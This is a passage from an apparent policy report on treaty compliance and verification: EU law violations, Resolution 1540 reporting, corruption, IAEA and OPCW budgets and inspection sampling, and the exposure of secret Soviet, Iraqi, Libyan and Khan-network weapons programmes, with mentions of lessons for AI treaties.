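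"Obstinate and Inefficient" found that politically powerful states were the most likely to violate European law and that small states with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. Among the large members, Britain and Germany complied better than France and Italy, which the study attributed to their more efficient administrations. The lack of capacity that Chayes and Chayes emphasize can explain the effect of bureaucracy, but not why powerful states broke the law more often. Those states were better able to withstand a conflict with the Commission and the other members.

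The data only include violations that the Commission noticed and chose to pursue. The Commission might hesitate to confront a powerful government, in which case the true effect of power would be larger than the study found. The results may also understate the importance of capacity elsewhere, because even the least efficient EU government has far more trained staff and money than many poor countries have. The EU also has a court whose rulings national judges apply, and no arms control treaty has an equivalent.

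Governments partly choose how much capacity they have. Downs notes that politicians often find the means to supervise their officials after a scandal or a fiscal crisis. An official may also carry out a treaty poorly because doing it well would take more effort or bring in less money. In international fisheries, the developed countries that broke catch limits could have paid for monitoring, but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others overfished. If members respond to every violation with financial help, some governments may learn that neglecting their obligations brings them money.

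### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, provides the widest test of weak states' ability to police a technology. It obliges all 193 UN members to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, including controls on exports and on sensitive materials at home. The Council imposed this duty, so states did not select themselves into it.

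By November 2025, 185 states had reported to the 1540 Committee on their laws and plans, and eight had never done so, according to the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). Thirty-nine had submitted a voluntary action plan. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as a point of contact, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

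These figures are weak evidence of enforcement, since a government's report can list measures it has not yet taken. Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have enacted national export control laws, although UNODA presents this as considerable progress over the past decade. Enforcing such laws also requires training customs officers to recognise restricted machine parts and paying them to look for them.

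The Security Council's review in 2027 should give a fuller picture. For that review, the UN is updating its country-by-country tables of laws and enforcement measures. Council members said in March 2026 that the work needed a full team of experts, but some of the posts were vacant. They also mentioned uneven capacity and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries.

The supply of help may not be the main constraint, however. In 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering assistance, and the 1540 Committee had received five new requests by November. If governments lacked only money and expertise, more of them would probably ask. Some may lack the staff to prepare a request, or may already get help directly from another country. Others probably have more urgent problems than weapons smuggling that might never happen.

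### What corruption adds

Measures of corruption could help predict where a law will fail in practice. Two countries may have identical export controls and equally well-trained customs officers, but if officers in one of them sell clearances, smugglers who pay will get through, a difference that would not appear in the 1540 reports.

It is hard to measure how much corruption adds to the effect of weak capacity, because countries that score badly on corruption indices also tend to be poor and to have weak administrations. The indices themselves rely mainly on the opinions of experts and business people. The outcome is also hard to measure, because a country that intercepts no smuggled goods may have no smuggling, or its officers may be deliberately ignoring it.

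In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) used parking tickets to separate corruption from capacity. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected UN diplomats in New York from having to pay parking fines. They found that diplomats from countries with high corruption scores accumulated far more unpaid tickets. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because all the diplomats were equally able to park legally. When the city began taking away the diplomatic licence plates of repeat offenders, unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

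This suggests that a corruption index contains some information about officials' willingness to break rules when they face no penalty, and that a credible penalty can outweigh that willingness. But illegal parking brings only a small gain, and New York could identify every offender from a licence plate. A customs officer who takes a bribe to clear a shipment can gain much more and is much harder to catch.

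National averages can also mislead. The nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan needed only a few weakly policed countries for its workshops and shipments. China has a powerful central government, but local enforcement there failed to stop factories from making a banned ozone-depleting gas. The people enforcing a technology limit therefore need to know where the weakest licensing offices are, which a country's overall score may not show.

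### Who inspects, and who may object

States may also comply less willingly if they think a treaty is policed unfairly. This has become easier to study because researchers at Uppsala University have compiled a database of 128 arms control agreements, part of the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Several teams analysed the database in 2026 for lessons for AI.

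*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 of the agreements. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, states inspect each other under 53% of mechanisms, and an international body inspects them under the rest. International bodies also run nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. States apparently prefer an institution for these inspections, perhaps because a rival's inspector would have little credibility with third parties.

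*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements on how thorough their verification was, using features such as how much access inspectors have and whether a state can delay or refuse a visit.

| Agreement | Number of parties | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Two | 58.7 |
| New START | Two | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Two | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Several | 48.8 |
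| Open Skies Treaty (surveillance flights) | Many | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | Many | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains them better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict inspections because each had as much to check as the other.

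The scores depend on the weights the team chose, and some of the rankings look odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The data also leave out failed negotiations. If governments usually abandon talks when they cannot agree on inspections, a database of signed agreements will make strict verification look easier to achieve than it is.

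The 128 agreements can also be coded by who may monitor, who must report and submit to checks, and who may contest a finding. Monitoring powers and the burden of compliance tend to rise together, while rights to contest findings increase less. Agreements with many members generally provide for more consultation but weaker inspection than agreements between two parties.

Counting rights in this way does not show which countries they affect. The checks in the Non-Proliferation Treaty look fairly mild on paper, but they fall on members without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers have no equivalent duty to open their arsenals. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join and later built nuclear weapons, though it also had security reasons for doing so. The Iran deal scores highest among the agreements with several parties, but its nuclear inspections applied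 only to Iran.

A right to contest findings would also help expose false alarms, but a guilty state can use it to delay a response. Treaty designers could limit this abuse by setting a short deadline for objections and letting inspectors keep their access in the meantime.

Strict verification does not seem to stop states from ratifying agreements they have signed. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that had failed to ratify it. If anything, that share was slightly lower for agreements with more mechanisms. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, as in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

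This result can be reconciled with the models in which costly enforcement deters states from joining, because governments that dislike a treaty's inspections may refuse to sign it, and so be left out of the calculation, or may have the inspections weakened before they sign. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also counted mechanisms without measuring how much each one costs or reveals. Their result is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a demanding inspection system for a new technology.

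### Telling inability from unwillingness

Inability is the better explanation for a breach when the government gains nothing from it and lacks the staff to comply. This is often true of missing reports, outdated control lists and private firms that export without a licence, especially in poor countries. Unwillingness is more likely when the government benefits from the breach, or when it has the means to comply but uses them for something else. The clearest case is a clandestine weapons programme, because a state that can build and supply a hidden enrichment plant has enough competent officials to complete a declaration.

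Corruption can involve both unwillingness and inability to enforce a rule. A customs officer who takes a bribe can enforce the rule but won't, while the officer's government may want to enforce it but be unable to control its staff. Technical training would do little for either of them. It would be better to check the officer's work independently, as in Gujarat, and to penalise the government if it refuses to allow this.

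Other members can learn something about a government's motives by offering it help and setting a deadline. A government that is short of staff has good reason to accept, while one hiding prohibited work has reason to refuse, because foreign experts might notice it. If the violation continues after the help arrives, lack of capacity becomes a less convincing excuse, and a penalty is easier to justify to undecided states.

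Members have time to investigate the cause of a violation when the problem is a missing export law, but not when inspectors lose track of plutonium metal, which a state could turn into bomb parts within days. For violations that urgent, members would have to agree on their response in advance and begin it before they know whether the cause was bad faith or poor record-keeping.

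## What inspection bodies are paid and what the money buys

Agreeing in advance on how to respond to a violation is of little use unless somebody notices it. Members have to pay for monitoring every year, including the many years when nobody cheats. The budgets of existing inspectorates show how much members have been willing to spend.

Four international bodies support the main bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and the OPCW sends them into chemical plants. The CTBTO, in Vienna, is the preparatory organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force. It already runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention organises meetings and collects members' information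 about their laboratories.

| Body | Yearly budget | Part for verification | Staff | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million | €171.4 million | About 2,500 | About 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations |
| OPCW | €82.9 million | €33.2 million | About 500 | Chemical industry (210 inspections in 2026) and remaining chemical weapons |
| CTBTO | About $130 million | Most of it | About 280 | Nuclear explosions, from about 300 stations and laboratories |
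| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | About $2 million, including meetings | None | 5 | Nothing |

The IAEA's budget figures for 2026 come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), and the OPCW's come from the budget decision its members adopted in November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Both organisations spend about two-fifths of their money on verification. The IAEA also works on nuclear safety, cancer care and nuclear power, and it spends €94.6 million on management and administration.

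### What a visit involves and what it costs

At a nuclear fuel plant, an IAEA inspector compares the operator's records with the state's reports to the Agency, then counts the containers and checks their serial numbers. A portable detector gives a rough measurement of their contents. The inspector sends small samples to the Agency's laboratories near Vienna for precise analysis, and wipes surfaces with cotton cloths that can pick up particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

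OPCW inspectors work under tighter limits. At plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals on the treaty's lists, they give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. At most other plants they give five days' notice and have 24 hours to tour the site, check the records and, occasionally, take samples.

The OPCW's verification budget comes to about €158,000 for each of its 210 industry inspections. The IAEA's comes to about €130,000 a year for each facility or location. IAEA inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field activities each year, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), so the budget comes to about €57,000 per activity.

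These averages overstate the cost of one more visit because they include spending on laboratories, satellite images, data analysis and inspectors' training. The OPCW plans 31 more industry inspections in 2027 than in 2026, while its verification budget rises by only €963,000. This suggests that each extra inspection costs roughly €31,000, a fifth of the average, assuming that the OPCW did not cut other verification work to make room.

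The averages also leave out substantial costs. Including verification's share of the IAEA's administrative costs would raise the figure per facility from €130,000 to about €168,000. Neither budget covers the time spent by firms that host inspectors, national authorities that prepare the declarations, or the intelligence services that find most of the hidden sites. Anyone estimating the cost of a new inspectorate, such as one for AI, would need to add these costs and separate the fixed cost of running the inspectorate from the cost of each visit.

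At €31,000 each, 210 inspections a year reach only about 4% of the roughly 5,000 declared chemical plants open to inspection. Even if a visit always found the violation, the inspection models imply that the penalty would have to be about 23 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

More money would not solve this problem for the OPCW, because the treaty limits the number of inspections. For most ordinary chemical plants, a country has to accept no more than three inspections a year plus one for every 20 such plants, up to a total of 20 inspections. A country with 100 plants can therefore receive eight inspections, which cover 8% of them. A country with 1,000 plants can receive 20, which cover 2%, so the largest chemical industries face the lowest inspection rates.

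### How the IAEA decides how much checking is enough

For each nuclear material, the IAEA sets a significant quantity, roughly enough for a first bomb, and a timeliness goal for how quickly it wants to detect the loss of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
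| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goal for plutonium metal allows a month between inspections, longer than the seven-day deadline in the inspection models, so a state could finish making bomb parts between two visits. Meeting the seven-day deadline would take weekly visits or inspectors who live at the site.

The last ingredient is a detection probability, traditionally 90% where the Agency wants high confidence and 20% where it accepts low confidence. Suppose a store holds N containers and a state would have to empty d of them to collect a significant quantity. If β is the chance of missing the theft that inspectors are willing to accept, the number of containers they need to measure is roughly

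n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If a state keeps plutonium in 400 containers of 2 kg each, it would have to empty four of them to divert 8 kg. Inspectors would need to measure 22 containers for a 20% chance of detecting this, and 175, about eight times as many, for a 90% chance.

A careful thief would take 20 grams from each container rather than empty any of them. That also adds up to 8 kg, but each container would be only 1% short, which a portable detector could easily miss. Inspectors would need precise laboratory measurements, and even those may not be enough at the largest plants. If a reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to 1%, they can be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even when nothing has been stolen. Extra sampling alone would not solve this problem, so the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring at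 such plants.

The Agency no longer applies these goals in the same way everywhere. Its analysts identify the plausible ways each state could obtain material for a bomb and direct more effort to the quickest ones. This answers part of the objection to a uniform inspection rate, since two states with identical reactors may differ in what else they could do with the fuel. In the early 2010s, Russia and some other members objected that the approach gave the Agency's staff too much discretion over whom to inspect.

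### When the money comes late

Assessed contributions are a legal obligation, but an inspectorate cannot collect them by force. When the OPCW's members adopted the 2026 budget, 32 of them were in arrears. Even when late payments arrive, the organisation may no longer be able to spend them on the inspections it had planned. It then records the money as a "cash surplus", a term it admits can be misleading. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million, mostly late contributions and similar leftovers, and members put half of it into cybersecurity and building security.

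The IAEA's financial difficulties have been larger. In November 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that the Agency was seriously short of cash. The EU (2025) replied that all its member states had paid in full. By May 2026, members owed the Agency €124.2 million, nearly a third of what it had charged them for 2025. The EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented. The Agency had spent 99.8% of its 2025 budget, so it had almost no unspent money to cover the shortfall.

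In June, Grossi warned that the Agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. According to the EU (2026), more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid. The Agency's inspectors were still visiting the Bushehr power plant in Iran in September, but Pearls and Irritations described the crisis as ongoing that month and blamed late payment by the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget.

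Some late payments are predictable. Since the 1980s the United States has usually paid its dues to international organisations late in the calendar year, from the budget for the fiscal year that starts in October. An inspectorate can plan around a payer that is always ten months late, as long as the money comes.

Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that in late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because of US arrears. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the organisation would pause operational activities in December to take stock. According to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), she also warned that operations might stop from 1 January to avoid commitments the organisation could not pay for.

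Cash reserves are too small to cover missed payments on this scale. The OPCW aims to hold €8–9 million, while a quarter of its budget is about €21 million. The IAEA has proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, which the EU (2026) supports. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of what members owed in May. Larger reserves would help with short delays, but a reserve large enough to replace the biggest payer's contribution for a year would make it easier for that payer to withhold it.

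When an inspectorate runs short of cash, inspections are an obvious thing to cut, because it has to keep paying salaries and rent but can cancel flights. If the press reports the shortage, a violator would know that the chance of a visit had fallen, which weakens the deterrent effect of an announced inspection rate.

### Frozen budgets and gifts

Even if members paid in full and on time, the IAEA would have less to spend in real terms. Its secretariat proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that would have kept up with inflation. Members chose zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros and cut €51.0 million from the proposal over the two years. The Agency had identified efficiency savings of €4.4 million, less than a tenth of that cut.

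Repeated budget freezes compound the loss. If prices rose by 3.8% a year, the rate behind the €51.0 million, a frozen budget would buy about 7% less after two years and 17% less after five. Meanwhile, the IAEA's workload is growing. Twenty countries have joined in ten years, and it already safeguards a record amount of nuclear material, before any of the planned expansion of nuclear power. The EU considers repeated freezes unsustainable but accepted the draft budget update for 2027 for the sake of consensus.

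These freezes go back to the 1980s, when the Geneva Group, a group of mostly Western contributors, began to demand that UN bodies keep their budgets level after inflation, whatever their tasks. Later the group demanded level budgets in cash terms, with no allowance for inflation. The same governments often made up part of the difference with voluntary contributions to programmes they liked.

The IAEA hopes donors will pay for €159.4 million of activities in 2026 that its regular budget does not cover. Donations let the Agency start urgent work without persuading 180 governments to raise their dues. But donors can choose what to support and when to stop, so donations suit a one-off project better than a duty that continues every year. The OPCW's members decided that its mission in Syria should depend mainly on donations. They also set up a special fund for the mission, but put only €438,498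 in it for 2026.

### What large payers can demand

A member of the IAEA loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions. Pearls and Irritations argues that this rule has prevented prolonged default but does little to stop delays. At current rates, the United States and China could together fall almost €400 million behind before both lost their votes. A government can therefore put great pressure on the Agency by paying late and still keep its vote.

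In 2002 the United States, then as now the OPCW's largest payer, wanted to remove the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani, and warned that its funding was at risk if he stayed. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement, but he believed the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant inspections there. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

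One case cannot show how often money changes an inspectorate's decisions, and less public cases would be hard to document. The Gujarat factories used their influence to get good reports about themselves. But the United States and China are recognised nuclear powers where the IAEA does little inspecting, so they would gain more from influencing which other states it pursues.

A funder may also withhold money from work it values. Stricker (October 2026) pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified the two agencies concerned as directly advancing American security. The arrears are therefore hard to read as a judgement that inspection is worthless, and showing a government how much it benefits from an inspectorate may not be enough to make it pay.

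### Paying other states to comply

Governments have sometimes spent far more on helping other states comply than on inspecting them. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to use up to $400 million of the defence budget to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The danger was that governments without money would lose track of warheads and materials, or that unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. The Montreal Protocol's fund similarly helps poorer members pay for compliance.

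Over the next two decades the Nunn–Lugar programme cost roughly $8 billion. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. American contractors cut up bombers and submarines, built a plant in Russia to destroy nerve agent, and improved security at weapons stores. Related programmes paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure, out of a poorly guarded warehouse in Kazakhstan.

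Dividing the cost by the number of warheads gives about $1 million each. Dismantling a warhead cost less than that, since the money also paid for work on chemical and biological weapons. But Russia would have retired many of the missiles without help, because START I already required deep cuts, so the cost of removing each weapon that Russia would otherwise have kept may be higher than $1 million.

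Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had all given up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. American money made this easier, but it was not the only cause, because it came with security assurances and pressure from Washington and Moscow. The three cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that help can produce compliance quickly when a government has decided to comply but cannot afford to. The managerial school of Chayes and Chayes would predict this.

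The programme achieved less where the two sides wanted different things. The United States spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then found that Russia had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. It also spent about $300 million on a secure plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals, but the two governments could not agree on how Americans would check what Russia put inside. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to the programme. In 2012 Russia said it would let the main agreement lapse, and most of the remaining cooperation ended within three years.

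### Whether inspection is cheap for what it prevents

Coe and Vaynman treat inspection budgets as negligible next to the cost of arms or war, and the totals support this. Verification at the four bodies costs about $360 million a year, including the whole test-ban budget. The world's armed forces spend that much in a little over an hour, based on the Stockholm research institute SIPRI's estimate of $2.7 trillion for 2024.

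If inspection costs C a year and a disaster would cost H, inspection pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least C/H. The IAEA's verification budget is about $190 million a year. If the disaster is a war costing $2 trillion, roughly what the United States spent on Iraq after 2003, inspection would need to lower its yearly chance by only about 0.01 percentage points.

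The calculation does not show that inspections meet that low threshold. Inspections did not prevent the 2003 war in Iraq, because the United States trusted its own assessment over the IAEA's.

The comparison also doesn't measure what a larger budget would add. The IAEA's workload depends largely on the quantity of nuclear material, so much of its routine work takes place in countries such as Japan and Canada, which few governments suspect of building a bomb. Those visits reassure neighbours, and they would matter if a country's intentions changed. But spending another €10 million on them would probably reduce the risk less than spending it on looking for undeclared sites, if inspectors could get into those sites.

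Lack of access often limits inspections more than lack of money. In 2015 the IAEA estimated that verifying the nuclear deal with Iran would cost an extra €9.2 million a year, about 5% of what it now spends on verification. By June 2026, according to the IAEA (2026), it had gone almost a year without checking Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it aims to check every month. Inspectors would still have lacked access to the bombed sites if member states had paid their arrears to the agency.

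Spending on monitoring achieves more when the monitoring doesn't require the suspected state's permission. North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty organization's (CTBTO) network detected all six of the country's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It detected the first even though the yield was less than a kiloton and the network was still incomplete. The same approach would work less well for chemical or biological weapons, because a secret laboratory doesn't send out a signal as a nuclear explosion does.

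Inspectors in Syria used to lack the government's full cooperation, and they may now lack money. Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Bashar al-Assad's government had declared, but Assad went on using chemical weapons. More visits to the declared stocks would not have stopped this. Since Assad's fall in December 2024, a new government has been helping inspectors deal with what is left. But the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and Deutsch reports that the OPCW may have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria. If the work is delayed until money arrives, the government may no longer be willing to let inspectors in.

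## Secret state weapons programmes and what happened when they were found

Even well-funded inspectors learn little about a building they cannot enter. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran each joined a treaty that banned a weapon, then did prohibited work where inspectors could not see it. Governments able to act failed to detect some of these violations. They knew about others, or had good reason to suspect them, but did too little or responded too late.

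| Programme | What inspectors could see | What exposed it | Time hidden | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Nothing | A defector in 1989 | 14 years | None |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Declared nuclear material | Defeat in war in 1991 | About 10 years | Forced disarmament, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait |
| Libyan nuclear weapons | A research centre | Intelligence about its suppliers in 2003 | About 20 years | None, and rewards for giving up |
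| Syrian chemical weapons | Declared sites and a few others | Inspectors' doubts from 2014, then a change of government | 12 years | Air strikes and loss of voting rights |
| Iranian nuclear weapons work | Declared sites, with wider access in some years | An exile group in 2002 | 17 years | UN sanctions, and later bombing |

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. Around the same time it founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation that developed weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. The programme eventually employed around 60,000 people. Nobody has published a reliable figure for its cost.

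Soviet leaders apparently did not believe that the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI encouraged this mistake by feeding Moscow false reports through double agents. Soviet biologists also promised that genetic engineering would produce new weapons, which brought money to their field. Inspections might have helped to remove distrust as a motive, since Soviet inspectors could have seen that the American plants had closed.

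In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so other members could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

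The doubts lasted until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments now had a first-hand witness, but they raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they wanted in ending the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and no government imposed a penalty.

### Bomb work beside an inspected reactor

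Iraq cheated even though it was being inspected. Its main nuclear centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the IAEA checked reactor fuel about twice a year. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq was at war with Iran and wanted to match Israel. Some historians argue that the Israeli attack turned a half-hearted programme into a determined one. Estimates of the programme's cost run to about $10 billion.

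The inspectors found all the material that Iraq had declared. They had no routine right to enter the other buildings. The Agency could request a special inspection, but it had no information about where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Iraq also planned to exploit the gaps between visits. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb within months. The American-led bombing campaign of January 1991 stopped the work.

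Inspectors learned how large Iraq's nuclear programme was only after the country's defeat, with the help of a defector. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm, and the sanctions it had imposed over the invasion of Kuwait were still in place. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have had several more years to work undisturbed.

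### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to the Iraqi case. Under the older agreements, a state mainly reports its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Under the Protocol it must also report uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has never declared.

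These rules would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less in finding Iraq's enrichment plants elsewhere, unless somebody had told the Agency where to sample.

Iran later provided a good test of the sampling. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors used the Protocol to visit three undeclared Iranian locations in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. The work that probably left these particles had ended more than fifteen years earlier. Iran had extensively cleaned a fourth location.

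The Protocol can also reveal violations before inspectors visit. In 2004, while preparing its first reports under the new rules, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. Because the experiment was so small and South Korea had decided to cooperate, the case shows more about honest governments with careless laboratories than about governments determined to cheat.

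The main burdens on governments were passing new laws, collecting reports from firms that had never dealt with the IAEA, and risking the exposure of secrets. The United States signed the Additional Protocol in 1998 but brought its version into force only in 2009, and that version lets it exclude any site on national security grounds. Other states can cover sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

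The IAEA recovered some of its costs by reducing routine checks in countries where it had found no sign of hidden work. In those countries it aims to detect the loss of spent fuel within a year instead of three months. This sensibly moves effort towards undeclared sites, but a government that hides its programme well enough to get a clean report will also receive fewer visits.

The Additional Protocol's most serious weakness is that states can refuse it. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Brazil, Egypt and Syria have not. Brazil, which enriches uranium, objects to accepting more duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Iran never ratified the Protocol but applied it for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021.

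### Libya buys a programme

Muammar Gaddafi wanted a nuclear bomb for prestige and to counter Israel. Libya had few engineers and little industry, so it tried to buy the technology that Iraq had tried to build. In 1997 it turned to A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan's network offered Libya a complete enrichment plant with training, and later supplied drawings of a warhead. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and reportedly paid $100 million or more.

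IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli, but they missed both Libya's undeclared uranium experiments at the same centre in the 1980s and its later purchases.

American and British intelligence services discovered Libya's purchases by penetrating the network that supplied them. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya had opened talks with Britain and the United States seven months earlier, so the seizure was probably not the only reason it gave up the programme that December. The searchers missed a container of parts. It reached Libya some months later, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

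Libya had not yet enriched any uranium. The IAEA's Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported this to the Security Council for information only and praised the country's cooperation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within the year.

Rewarding Libya gave it a reason to confess, which helped to end the programme quickly and expose its suppliers. It also meant that Gaddafi lost little by trying to acquire weapons. The same bargain is now harder to offer because NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him in 2011, and North Korea publicly cited Libya as a warning against giving up weapons.

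### Where the Khan network worked

Khan's suppliers and agents split the work between countries, so that few of the firms involved needed to know what they were helping to build.

| Country | Part in the network | Export controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Front companies and shipping through Dubai | No dedicated law until 2007 |
| Malaysia | A factory that made centrifuge parts | No comprehensive law until 2010 |
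| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | Licensing, and membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group from 2000 |
| South Africa | Piping to feed uranium gas through centrifuges | A strict weapons law, and membership of the group from 1995 |
| Switzerland and Germany | Engineers and specialised equipment | Long-established licensing |

In Dubai and Malaysia, customs officers had little legal basis for stopping the shipments. The Malaysian police concluded that the factory believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry. There is little public evidence that the network bribed officials in either place, and it had little need to, given how weak their legal powers were. Paying honest customs officers more or auditing their work would therefore have achieved little until the law required a licence. Two months after Khan's confession, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1540 that every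 state adopt such laws.

The network also operated in countries with competent governments. Its German, Swiss and South African members understood the licensing rules and knew how to make a sensitive order look ordinary. Government competence helped more with prosecution, but the results were still modest. A German court sentenced one engineer to five and a half years in prison. South African courts gave two men suspended sentences after plea bargains.

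The Swiss government destroyed many of the files in its case against a family of engineers who had also been working for the CIA, as the United States had wanted. The CIA, which was best placed to expose the network, therefore made it harder to punish some of the network's members.

### What Pakistan's officials knew

In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology and said that the government had not authorised it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let the IAEA or American investigators question him directly. Khan later withdrew the confession and said he had taken the blame for others.

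Khan ran a state laboratory under military guard, and some of the centrifuges he sold came from its stock. Musharraf himself wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges to North Korea. The laboratory was unusually free from audits and customs checks because Pakistan had needed to smuggle in parts for its own bomb, and Khan could use that freedom to send equipment out.

It is much less clear who approved the sales. Official involvement is most plausible in the sales to North Korea, which was selling Pakistan missiles at the time. Khan released what he said was a North Korean letter from 1998 that mentions payments of more than $3 million to senior Pakistani officers. The officers denied taking any money, and Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery. There is less evidence that the army's leaders approved the sales to Libya, which Khan's own profits are enough to explain.

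These possibilities call for different remedies. If Khan acted alone, Pakistan needed auditors who could enter its most secret laboratory, but if his superiors approved, those auditors would have reported to people who already knew what he was doing.

Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sales did not break it. Foreign governments could still have imposed heavy penalties, but the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and mostly limited its response to sanctions on the laboratory and on individuals.

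Pakistan did help to clear up one suspicion. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran. The traces could have been taken as proof that Iran had made the material itself, but Iran said they came from second-hand equipment. Two years later Pakistan let the IAEA test some of its centrifuge parts, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

### Syria: doubts without proof

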